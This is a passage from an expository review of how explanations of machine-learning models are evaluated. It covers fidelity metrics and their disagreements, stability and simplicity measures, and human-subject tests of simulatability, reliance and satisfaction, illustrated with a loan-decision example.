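In the *M4* benchmark of explanation methods, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) deleted parts of photographs and measured how far an image classifier's confidence fell. Deleting pixels in random order gave a deletion score of 0.599, almost as high as the 0.628 for the order given by GradCAM, a popular saliency method. Nearly any deletion seems to have ruined the prediction. Comparing each deletion order with its reverse cancels most of this damage. The gap between the two scores was 0.424 for GradCAM and 0.008 for the random order.

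Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared saliency methods on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, a method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient had the best deletion score. When they used random colours, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored best. The colour matters partly because painting over an edge in the average colour changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible. Choosing a replacement is harder for documents because the text, the layout and the image each need their own replacement value, as Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *DocXEval*.

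One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to delete the features from the training data and train a new model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez object that this no longer tests the original model. If the lender's network relies on income and the new model can use rent instead, accuracy may barely change, and income will wrongly appear unimportant.

Researchers can also build data in which they know which features a correct prediction depends on. Li and colleagues painted patches onto photographs and reversed the labels of those photographs, so that a network could predict the reversed labels only by detecting the patch. They measured how well each explanation picked out the patch. For example, if a patch covers 100 pixels and an explanation highlights 120, of which 90 are in the patch, the explanation has a precision of 90/120 = 0.75 and a recall of 90/100 = 0.90.

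Three established methods got between 0.998 and 1.000 on Li and colleagues' overlap score, while random explanations got 0.078. The score therefore distinguished useless explanations from good ones but could hardly distinguish the good ones from each other. Baer and colleagues add that high accuracy on synthetic data doesn't guarantee that the model uses the intended feature.

### Fidelity and plausibility

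An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person. Suppose the lender's network refuses the applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation cites the three late payments. Applicants and loan officers will probably find this convincing, since late payments are a sensible reason to refuse. A deletion test would expose the error, because replacing the late payments with the average would leave the network's output unchanged. Mistakes like this can conceal discrimination. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, warn that a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

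Real explanation methods can fail in a similar way. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an experiment with a network trained on randomly labelled handwritten digits. The network did no better than guessing, yet many saliency methods produced sensible-looking maps for an image of a zero. Someone who saw only the map could easily conclude that the network had learned to recognise zeros. The maps may look sensible partly because some methods multiply a pixel's influence by its brightness. A black background then scores zero whatever the network has learned, and the digit stands out.

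An explanation can also be implausible but correct, such as LIME's finding that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" to detect atheism. Scores for overlap with human annotations therefore measure plausibility, not fidelity. Finding out whether more faithful explanations also help people requires experiments.

### Disagreement among fidelity metrics

Tomsett and colleagues found that tests of fidelity did not rank explanations in roughly the same order, as they should if they all measured the same property. The comparison included an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network and so explains nothing about it. It scored badly when they deleted the most important pixels first, but best when they deleted the least important first. The two tests also ranked the real methods in roughly opposite orders. Part of the reversal came from how the test treats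 negative scores, and the experiment covered only one network, but it shows that a fidelity test can give a high score to an explanation that has no fidelity.

The M4 benchmark covered more models and metrics. These are its results for three methods on one image classifier, with the best score in each row in bold:

| Metric | GradCAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most important first | 0.628 | **0.709** | 0.701 |
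| Gap between deletion orders | **0.424** | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Agreement across models | **0.835** | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 2.496 | 2.373 | **2.323** |
| Overlap with planted patch | **1.000** | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Every method scores best on at least one metric. "Agreement across models" compares one network's explanation with the average explanation of several networks for the same image. This is a doubtful measure of fidelity, because an edge detector would produce the same map for every network and get a perfect score.

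Across all networks and methods, the gap between deletion orders had a correlation of 0.58 with agreement across models. Infidelity had a correlation of −0.59 with agreement across models. Lower infidelity is better, so these two metrics tended to agree. Ordinary deletion scores were almost unrelated to either of them. These figures pool different networks, so they partly reflect differences between networks rather than between explanation methods.

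Later studies mostly confirm the problem. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that fidelity metrics also disagree for models that use tabular data, as a lender's model would. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two fidelity tests to explanations written by language models. On one dataset, the tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations, averaged over four models. Two unrelated tests that each passed half the explanations would disagree on about 50%.

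Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on models that process documents and found more agreement, with several fidelity metrics agreeing moderately or strongly. They judged the infidelity metric unreliable, although in M4 it had agreed with two other metrics. The most faithful method overall was occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. Deletion tests do much the same, so occlusion may have had an advantage. Li and colleagues note a similar overlap between LIME and deletion tests.

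Researchers can choose between metrics by testing them on explanations whose quality is already known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines a metric's "diagnosticity" as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. In practice, the paper compares real explanations with random ones. This is a useful minimum standard, but a metric can pass it and still be unable to separate two good explanations. A stricter check is to use a readable model, for which the correct explanations are known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tests four metrics on decision trees and concludes that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

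### Why exact measurements can disagree

Li and colleagues call their benchmark objective because its results depend only on the explanation methods and the models. The scores are repeatable, but the ranking also depends on which score the researcher picks, as it does with counts of a model's size.

Shanklin and colleagues show that metrics can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the measurement. In their example, a model has four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three attributions, each with a different pair of features at the top:

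| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop after removing the pair (higher is better) | Drop after keeping only the pair (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 14 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | **13** |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | **19** | 14 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. Infidelity here tests whether the attribution predicts the effect of changing one feature at a time. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the pair of features, and sufficiency tests whether that pair is enough to produce the output without the other features.

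Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "fidelity" doesn't specify what an explanation is supposed to show about the model, and that the purpose of the explanation should decide which claim to test. This seems right, and such criteria can still be called objective in part, because once a researcher has fixed the question, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a statement that one method is more faithful than another is incomplete without that question. Differences in purpose also can't justify every disagreement. Average and random replacement colours produced different rankings, though they hardly correspond to two different questions about the model.

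### Interaction strength

Metrics can conflict like this because features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the loan formula, two fewer late payments add 10 points whatever the applicant's income. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, say that features j and k do not interact if the model can be written as

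f(x) = a(all features except j) + b(all features except k)

They then calculate the share of pairs that interact. In the loan tree, late payments interact with both income and debts, because the number of late payments determines which of the two the tree tests. Income and debts never appear on the same path and don't interact, so the share is two thirds.

This count ignores how strong an interaction is. The H-statistic, an older measure, compares a pair's joint effect with the sum of its separate effects:

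H² = Σ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σ PDⱼₖ²

PDⱼ is the model's average output at a given value of feature j, minus the overall average, and PDⱼₖ is the same for a pair of values of features j and k. The sums run over the cases. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to a risk score only when they occur together, and that all four combinations are equally common. The overall average is 1, so the joint effect is 3 when both are present and −1 otherwise. Each feature's separate effect is 1 when present and −1 when absent. Subtracting both separate effects from the joint effect leaves 1 or −1 for every combination, so H² = 4/12, or one third.

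An attribution has to divide such an effect between the features, and the division can change which reasons a refused applicant is given. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in a refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with both problems above, a missed debt that adds 3 to the risk score and recent credit enquiries that add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed debt and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed problem. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

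Measuring each feature's effect separately would not always be better. If a penalty applies when an applicant has at least one of two problems, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so separate measurement would attribute none of the penalty to either problem.

### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input barely changes. Two common measures of instability are

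max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

where x′ ranges over inputs close to x. If only the refused applicant's income varies, by up to £1,000, its Shapley value changes by at most 1 point, so the max-sensitivity is 1. A stability test can catch methods whose explanations depend on chance. LIME, for example, uses random variations on a case, so two runs can give the same applicant different reasons.

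Programs usually estimate the maximum from a small sample of nearby inputs. *VARSHAP* (2025) used 10 and *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) used 20. The sample's maximum can't exceed the true maximum and may fall below it, so these estimates tend to make explanations look more stable than they are.

Stability isn't always desirable. The loan tree approves an applicant with one late payment and debts of £20,000, but refuses the same applicant if the debts are £20,100. A faithful explanation should change at that point, because the decision does. A method that gave the same feature scores for every applicant would be perfectly stable but useless.

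Stability can also mean that an explanation stays the same when the lender retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) all at once. If salary and total income carry almost the same information, the model may rely on salary after one training run and on total income after the next. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two models. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the two features tied.

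### Simplicity and breadth

An explanation is broad if it applies to many cases. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose measures of simplicity and breadth. They intend these measures to help choose a few explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

For feature attributions, they supplement the usual count of non-zero scores with an "effective complexity", which can also leave out features that barely matter. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be fixed to keep the model's expected error below a chosen tolerance while the others vary. For the refused applicant, assuming unrelated features with the same averages and spreads as before, fixing late payments and income leaves an average squared error of 104, while fixing only late payments leaves 374. The effective complexity is therefore 2 with a tolerance of 150 and 1 with a tolerance of 400. A low value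 means the explanation is simple and broad, since it covers every applicant who shares the few fixed values.

On the news excerpt they also used to test monotonicity, the effective complexity was 17 words for the plain gradient and 6 for integrated gradients. They kept only those words and replaced the rest at random. The network gave the same topic 77% of the time with the 17 words and 76% with the 6, so the shorter explanation was about as good a guide to the network's output.

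When an explanation consists of examples, simplicity is the number of examples. Breadth is their diversity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez calculate from the distances between them. They also measure "non-representativeness", the average error from treating the model's outputs for the examples as the output they are meant to explain. They compared three methods that each chose six examples of every handwritten digit:

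| Measure | K-medoids | MMD | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity (higher is better) | 8.81 | 9.59 | 11.01 |
| Non-representativeness (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The most representative examples were the least diverse. Someone who saw only the K-medoids examples of the digit 4 might conclude that the network identifies a 4 by its thin strokes and open top, but the other methods found images with closed tops that the network also classified as 4.

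## Simulatability, usability and satisfaction

An explanation can be faithful, stable and simple and still leave a loan officer unable to say what the model will do with the next applicant. Finding out requires a test on people. Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's outputs, usability is how well and how quickly they can do a job with the model's help, and satisfaction is how they rate the experience. Researchers use these tests:

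| Criterion | What the participant does | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output | Share correct, or average distance from the output |
| Verification | Says whether a stated output is really the model's | Share correct |
| Counterfactual simulation | Names a change to the input that would change the output | Share of changes that work |
| Error detection | Gives their own answer when the model is wrong | Distance from the model's wrong answer |
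| Weight of advice | Gives an estimate before and after seeing the model's | Size of the revision relative to the gap |
| Task success | Makes the real decision with the model's help | Accuracy against what is true |
| Response time | Any of the tasks above | Seconds |
| Self-report | Rates statements about satisfaction, trust or predictability | Average rating |

### Predicting what the model does

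*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) uses the simulation error |m − u| for forward simulation tests where the output is a number. Here m is the model's output and u is the participant's guess at it. If the loan formula gives an applicant 23 and the officer guesses 18, the error is 5.

A good score should mean that the participant knows how the model gets from inputs to outputs, but they can also get one by guessing. Someone who always answers "approve" will score well if the model approves most applicants, as a trivial surrogate would. Prior knowledge can also produce a good score, and is harder to rule out. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) used a program that judges the mood of restaurant reviews by adding up scores for single words. It rates "I like it!" as positive, as anyone would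 expect, but it also rates "Wasn't good..." as positive, which only someone who has learned how the program works would predict. A test therefore needs cases in which the model's output differs from what common sense would predict.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, took several precautions in a pilot study with 24 students. Their models classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous and wines as high or low quality, but the students saw only the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2". Each student predicted an output first without the explanation, as a baseline, and then again with it. The researchers also hid the explanation's prediction so that students couldn't copy it.

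Verification is easier than prediction because the participant only has to check an answer. If an officer sees the output "refuse" for an applicant whose details give a score of 23, the officer should say that the formula did not produce it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a similar test for topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. Participants have to tell the model's real output from a corrupted version, for example by noticing that "giraffe" does not belong with "loan", "debt" and "interest". Random answers to a yes-or-no question are right half the time, and anyone who speaks the language can pick out "giraffe" without knowing anything about the model.

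Counterfactual simulation requires participants to work backwards from a different decision to the change that would produce it. For the refused applicant, a participant could answer that income must rise by £15,000. Participants could guess from common sense that a higher income would help, and a rise to a million pounds would always work, so the test has to restrict the answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change to one feature. In their main study, with 340 participants, people were less accurate at counterfactual than at forward simulation, so a good forward score is weak evidence that a refused applicant could work out what to change.

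The main study also found that people predicted less accurately when they had to remember a decision tree than when they could look at it, so forward simulation scores depend partly on whether people can see the explanation while predicting.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

Someone can predict a model's output perfectly without asking whether that output makes sense. Suppose a clerk enters an income of £300,000 instead of £30,000 for the refused applicant. The score becomes 300 − 10 − 15 = 275, and an officer who knows the formula will correctly predict an approval, even without noticing the extra zero.

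Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested prediction and error detection in the same experiment. They asked 1,250 people online to estimate apartment prices in New York, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs. Participants were then shown an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Those who had seen the weights corrected this mistake less, staying closer to the inflated price than those who had not.

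Distance from the model's wrong answer is an imperfect measure of error detection, because a participant who ignores the model or answers carelessly will also be far from it. Researchers therefore need to test the same people on ordinary cases, where following the model is usually wise. In this experiment, participants would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had adopted the model's price.

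### Weight of advice and reliance

Weight of advice measures how far people revise an estimate after seeing the model's:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's output and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, the model predicts 10%, and the officer settles on 15%. The weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. It would be 0 if the officer stayed at 30%, 0.5 if they averaged the two figures, and 1 if they adopted the model's.

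The measure distinguishes between people who would look the same if only their final estimates were compared with the model's. An officer who moves from 30% to 12% and one who says 12% from the start both finish 2 points from the model's estimate, but their weights of advice are 0.9 and 0.

The formula ignores direction, so an officer who reacts to the model by moving from 30% to 40% also scores 0.5. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, and it can become very large when the two are close. Most importantly, a high weight shows that the model influenced someone, which is desirable only if the model was right, and a person who defers to save effort without understanding anything gets a perfect score of 1.

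Studies of yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. People can over-rely on AI by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Eight of the experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, but that figure combines accepting correct advice with accepting wrong advice.

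About half of the experiments used a stricter pair of measures, which count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Suppose an officer's first answer is wrong and the model's is right for 20 applicants, and the officer switches to the model's answer for 15 of them. The officer's relative AI reliance is 15/20 = 0.75. For another 10 applicants, the officer is right and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the first answer for 4, so the relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. An officer who always switched to the model's answer would score 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance.

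Testing explanations only on cases where the advice is correct can make them seem more useful than they are. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the result as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

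### Success at the real task, and speed

Performance on the real task is the most direct test of whether an explanation is useful, but any improvement may come from the model's output rather than the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the length of pregnancies from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate. Adding an explanation reduced the error only slightly further, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Comparing only clinicians working alone with clinicians who had both the estimate and the explanation would have made the explanation look very effective. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by always accepting its estimate. A high score on this task could therefore come from deferring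 to the model as well as from understanding it.

Researchers often use forward simulation as a cheaper substitute for the real task. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues which found that such tests have limited power to predict success at real tasks. One likely reason is that people deciding whether to take a model's advice need to know when it is likely to be wrong, which forward simulation does not test. Liao and colleagues suggest testing directly whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain.

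A short response time may mean that an explanation is clear, or that participants did not read it. Flat payment can encourage haste. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid each participant in their first experiment $2.50, so anyone who rushed earned more per hour. A bonus for correct answers weakens this incentive. In one of Schuff and colleagues' experiments, people who took longer tended to predict the system's behaviour more accurately.

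Speed can also conflict with satisfaction. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices. All the explanations made people slower to choose a recommendation, although people said they understood the recommendations better. Structured explanations took less time than unstructured ones, but people were less satisfied with an adaptive structured version than with always-visible unstructured text.

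### Satisfaction with empty explanations

Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust by averaging people's agreement with several statements. A high score shows that participants felt satisfied or trusted the system. This could be because the explanation was good, but also because the interface was pleasant, because they succeeded at the task, or simply because they were shown something that looked like an explanation.

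Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this last possibility with "placebic" explanations, a term from the photocopier experiment on empty reasons. These are worded like explanations but add no information. The task was to choose the best age, from 62 to 70, for people to start claiming a US Social Security pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments, but for fewer years.

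The researchers recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best claiming ages after each answer. One group received no explanations. The second received "placebic" explanations, which only restated the answer, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring the person the most money in the long run. The third received "actionable" explanations, for instance that the person will live a long time and should therefore wait for larger monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

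| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller test errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Compared with the group given no explanation, it earned significantly larger bonuses, but the difference in average error could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

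Even so, the placebic and actionable groups were similarly satisfied with the AI assistant that gave the explanations. A statistical test indicated that any difference was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale. One could not tell from these ratings alone which explanations had taught people anything.

Satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07), but people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39 with error) and more likely to say that the explanations had helped them (r = −0.32). However, participants saw their test results before they filled in the survey, so those who did well may have concluded that the practice and the explanations had helped. The placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations. The experiment is good evidence that people can be as satisfied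 with an empty explanation as with a useful one, but not that they are more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none.

Ratings can sometimes identify who benefits from explanations. In the ultrasound study, clinicians who considered the explanations more helpful tended to be those whose estimates the explanations had improved.

### A scale for perceived predictability

The mismatch between ratings and performance may arise because satisfaction and trust are too far removed from what the performance tests measure. Schuff and colleagues developed a rating scale that is much closer to forward simulation. It measures perceived predictability, or how able people feel to predict a system's behaviour.

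Participants rate six statements from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Two statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give," are about overall predictability. Two are about whether the person has seen enough of the system's responses to predict it. The other two are about whether the person can tell the reasons for its decisions and whether its behaviour follows a consistent pattern. The separate pairs can help show whether people find a system unpredictable because they have seen too little of it or because it behaves randomly.

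Schuff and colleagues began with 60 candidate statements and reduced them to six using input from six experts, written interviews with 25 people, and a study with 200 participants. The study used an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Its five versions differed in how many examples participants saw and how consistent the system was, and ratings differed significantly for six of the ten pairs of versions. Answers to the six statements agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. The statements therefore measure much the same thing, although people's feelings may still be incorrect.

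A second study, also with 200 participants, compared the ratings with performance. Participants saw 20 decisions by the restaurant-review program, predicted its decisions on new sentences, and then filled in the scale. The correlation between ratings and correct predictions was close to zero (0.05). When the researchers added random noise to the program's word scores, people's predictions became less accurate, but their ratings did not fall. Colouring the important words led to higher ratings than showing the same information in bar charts, but did not improve predictions. Only 25 people saw each version of the program or explanation, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

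The researchers suggest that participants felt they understood the program because they could judge the mood of the reviews themselves. Participants could not rely on their own judgment in this way with the invented shapes, which may be why unpredictability affected ratings in the first study but not in the second. If so, people's ratings may be least reliable for tasks they already know how to do.

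In a statistical model that also accounted for trust, response time and other factors, higher perceived predictability was associated with somewhat better predictions and higher trust with worse ones, which is a reason to measure the two separately. But the raw correlation was near zero, so the perceived predictability scale cannot replace forward simulation. It is more useful as an addition, to find people who are wrongly confident or wrongly doubtful. Schuff and colleagues cite an example of wrong doubt from education, in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less.

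### Lay participants and experts

The meaning of all these scores depends on who the participants are. A doctor may predict a medical model's output well because the model usually agrees with other doctors, while a lay person with the same score must have learned more from the explanation. Experts' ratings may also reflect whether an explanation matches what they already know, as in Han and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays.

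Most experiments on reliance use lay people. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments did so, with an average of 309 participants, and that many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. Someone who has no stake in a decision may put little effort into checking the advice. These experiments can still test general claims about how people read explanations, but they are weak evidence about how doctors will behave with patients.

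Experiments in healthcare have more relevant participants but far fewer of them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies, 75 of which included people with formal medical knowledge. The studies had an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues think samples this small cannot support meaningful conclusions, and recommend detailed interviews when experts are hard to recruit.

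Experience has an inconsistent effect on performance. Among the studies in the review, one found that senior doctors did better than junior ones, and another found no significant difference. In a third, explanations helped the most experienced participants, while the least experienced did worse with explanations than with the AI's output alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that more experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less. This may be reasonable, since they have less to gain from it, but individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Professional status is also a poor guide to expertise in a particular task. The clinicians in the ultrasound study had no training in estimating the length of a pregnancy from images, which may have made them more willing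 to defer to the model.

Understanding was the most common human measure in the 82 healthcare studies, appearing in 33, followed by trust in about 30. Performance appeared in 23, speed in 12 and satisfaction in 11. But 17 studies measured understanding only by self-report, and just two used questionnaires to test how participants thought the system worked. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study, most experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the main features, but still did not understand how the model behaved.

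Only two of the studies measured reliance, partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. They classify changes of mind after seeing the machine's output as "explanation power", whereas Raees and Papangelis would treat them as reliance behaviour. Comparing ratings across studies is even harder, because most of the healthcare studies used questionnaires written for that study and almost none reused questions from earlier work.

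## Experiments on whether smaller models and explanations help people

If sparsity is a good proxy for understanding, people should do better on these tests when a model or explanation has fewer parts. The most informative experiments change the size of a model, or how much of it people see, and keep everything else as similar as possible, because small and large models usually differ in accuracy too. The main ones date from 2011 to 2019.

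### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity make a rule set hard to use. They wrote the rules by hand so they could change one property at a time. The rules were about invented aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Some participants read rules about which foods an alien wants in different situations, and others about which medicines suit its symptoms.

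Each participant saw a few facts about an alien, the rules, and a list showing which foods or medicines belong to each category. There were three tasks. In forward simulation, participants chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a suggested one did. In the third task, they decided whether replacing one fact about the alien would make a correct suggestion wrong or a wrong one correct. This is easier than naming a change that would alter the output, because participants are given the change.

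Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. Two experiments varied the number of rules (lines) and the number of terms in each rule's output. Two varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. The last two varied how often the conditions that applied to the alien appeared. The table gives the estimated extra time for each added unit.

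| What increased | Range | Medicines (seconds per unit) | Recipes (seconds per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 to 10 | 1.17 (p < 0.001) | 1.01 (p = 0.003) |
| Terms in each output | 2 to 5 | 2.35 (p < 0.001) | 1.57 (p = 0.038) |
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 6.04 (p < 0.001) | 5.88 (p < 0.001) |
| Repetitions of a condition | 2 to 5 | 1.90 (p = 0.247) | 0.88 (p = 0.463) |

Going from one concept to five therefore added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. Repetition had no clear effect, although the estimate for medicines doesn't rule out about five extra seconds per repetition.

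The evidence on length is weaker than the evidence on concepts. Lage and colleagues ran 66 tests, so their correction required a p-value below about 0.0008 for significance. They write that the effects of length on time were significant only for recipes, but the p-values they report are below this threshold only for medicines. They probably swapped the two names in the text.

Concepts may have taken participants more time partly because of how the researchers wrote the questions. In their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), they explain that participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply. Each extra concept therefore added a reasoning step, while an extra line only added text to scan. A concept is also a larger unit than a line to scan, so the experiment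 does not show that concepts are harder than an equal amount of other text.

The researchers expected people to be faster when a concept had a name, because a name makes the rules shorter. For example, the lender could define "risky" as having debts above £20,000 or at least two late payments, and then write "if risky and income is below £45,000, refuse". In the experiments, people were faster when the rule contained the whole definition instead of the name, by 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for recipes, possibly because they could find everything in one long line instead of looking in two places.

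This result may not apply to familiar concepts. Participants had never seen the aliens' concepts, and each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so they gained little from learning its name. A loan officer who talks about "risky" applicants every day would not need to look up the definition. Lage and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

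No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that size never causes mistakes, because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies with time limits, people made many more mistakes. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed two rounds of practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 participants. Larger rule sets might well cause more errors among the excluded participants.

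The three tasks gave similar rankings of the kinds of complexity, but they were not equally hard. In the experiments on length, the question about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got it wrong more often. Difficulty ratings mostly followed response time. Each new concept raised the rating by about 0.2 on a five-point scale, and each line by 0.05. Lage and colleagues warn that participants may have disliked slow questions only because those questions lowered their hourly pay.

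### Steps to an answer and total size

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) had already separated the amount of reasoning from the size of the model. Its trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. The 69 participants were researchers, university staff and students, and most knew something about data mining. Of the 69, 52 answered all 98 questions.

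The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node, and the "question depth", which is the number of tests on the longest path a person must follow to answer. Question depth can differ within one tree. For example, in a chain-shaped tree with five leaves, one applicant may reach a decision after one test while another needs four.

When people classified an animal, greater question depth significantly increased their response times in 13 of 18 comparisons and their difficulty ratings in 16 of 18. More leaves also slowed people down, but not when the answer was near the top of the tree. Accuracy was about 98% and did not depend on any of these properties, probably because the task was easy.

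Another task required participants to find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that can't fly. They had to look through much more of the tree, and the number of leaves mattered more than in the other tasks. Only 73% of answers were correct. Data-mining experts got 89% right and students 64%, so an experiment with students alone would have made the task look harder than it is for experts. The experiment included only eight of these questions, covering four trees, so the evidence on size is limited.

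The participants also rated how comprehensible each tree was as a whole. The average rating of difficulty correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.57 with the depth of the tree and 0.17 with the number of branches at each node. These correlations come from 11 small trees, none of which people found difficult on average. Even so, they show that the best measure of size can depend on the test, since it was the number of leaves for ratings but question depth for the time people took to classify cases.

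Piltaver and colleagues suggest a measure that takes account of how people will use the tree:

Σₗ wₗdₗ

Here dₗ is the number of tests needed to reach leaf l, and wₗ is a weight, such as the share of cases that end there. Suppose the lender has a chain-shaped tree with five leaves, and 60% of applicants reach a decision after one test, 20% after two, 10% after three and 10% after four. The weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.7 tests. The small loan tree has four leaves but always takes two tests, so the larger tree is slightly quicker to use on average.

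How a tree is presented can affect people's preferences as much as its size does. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92, a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful feature names to meaningless ones by 1.54.

Another advantage of counting steps is that it applies to different types of model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a computer performs to classify one case in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They then asked 1,000 people to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression or a very small neural network. For the last two, participants filled in a form that led them through the arithmetic. They then had to give the output for a slightly different case without going through the form again. The table shows the results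 for participants who said they were confident in their answers.

| Model | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so guessing would give about 50% on each case. People could carry out the neural network's calculation when a form guided them, but they did no better than guessing when they had to say how its output would respond to a change.

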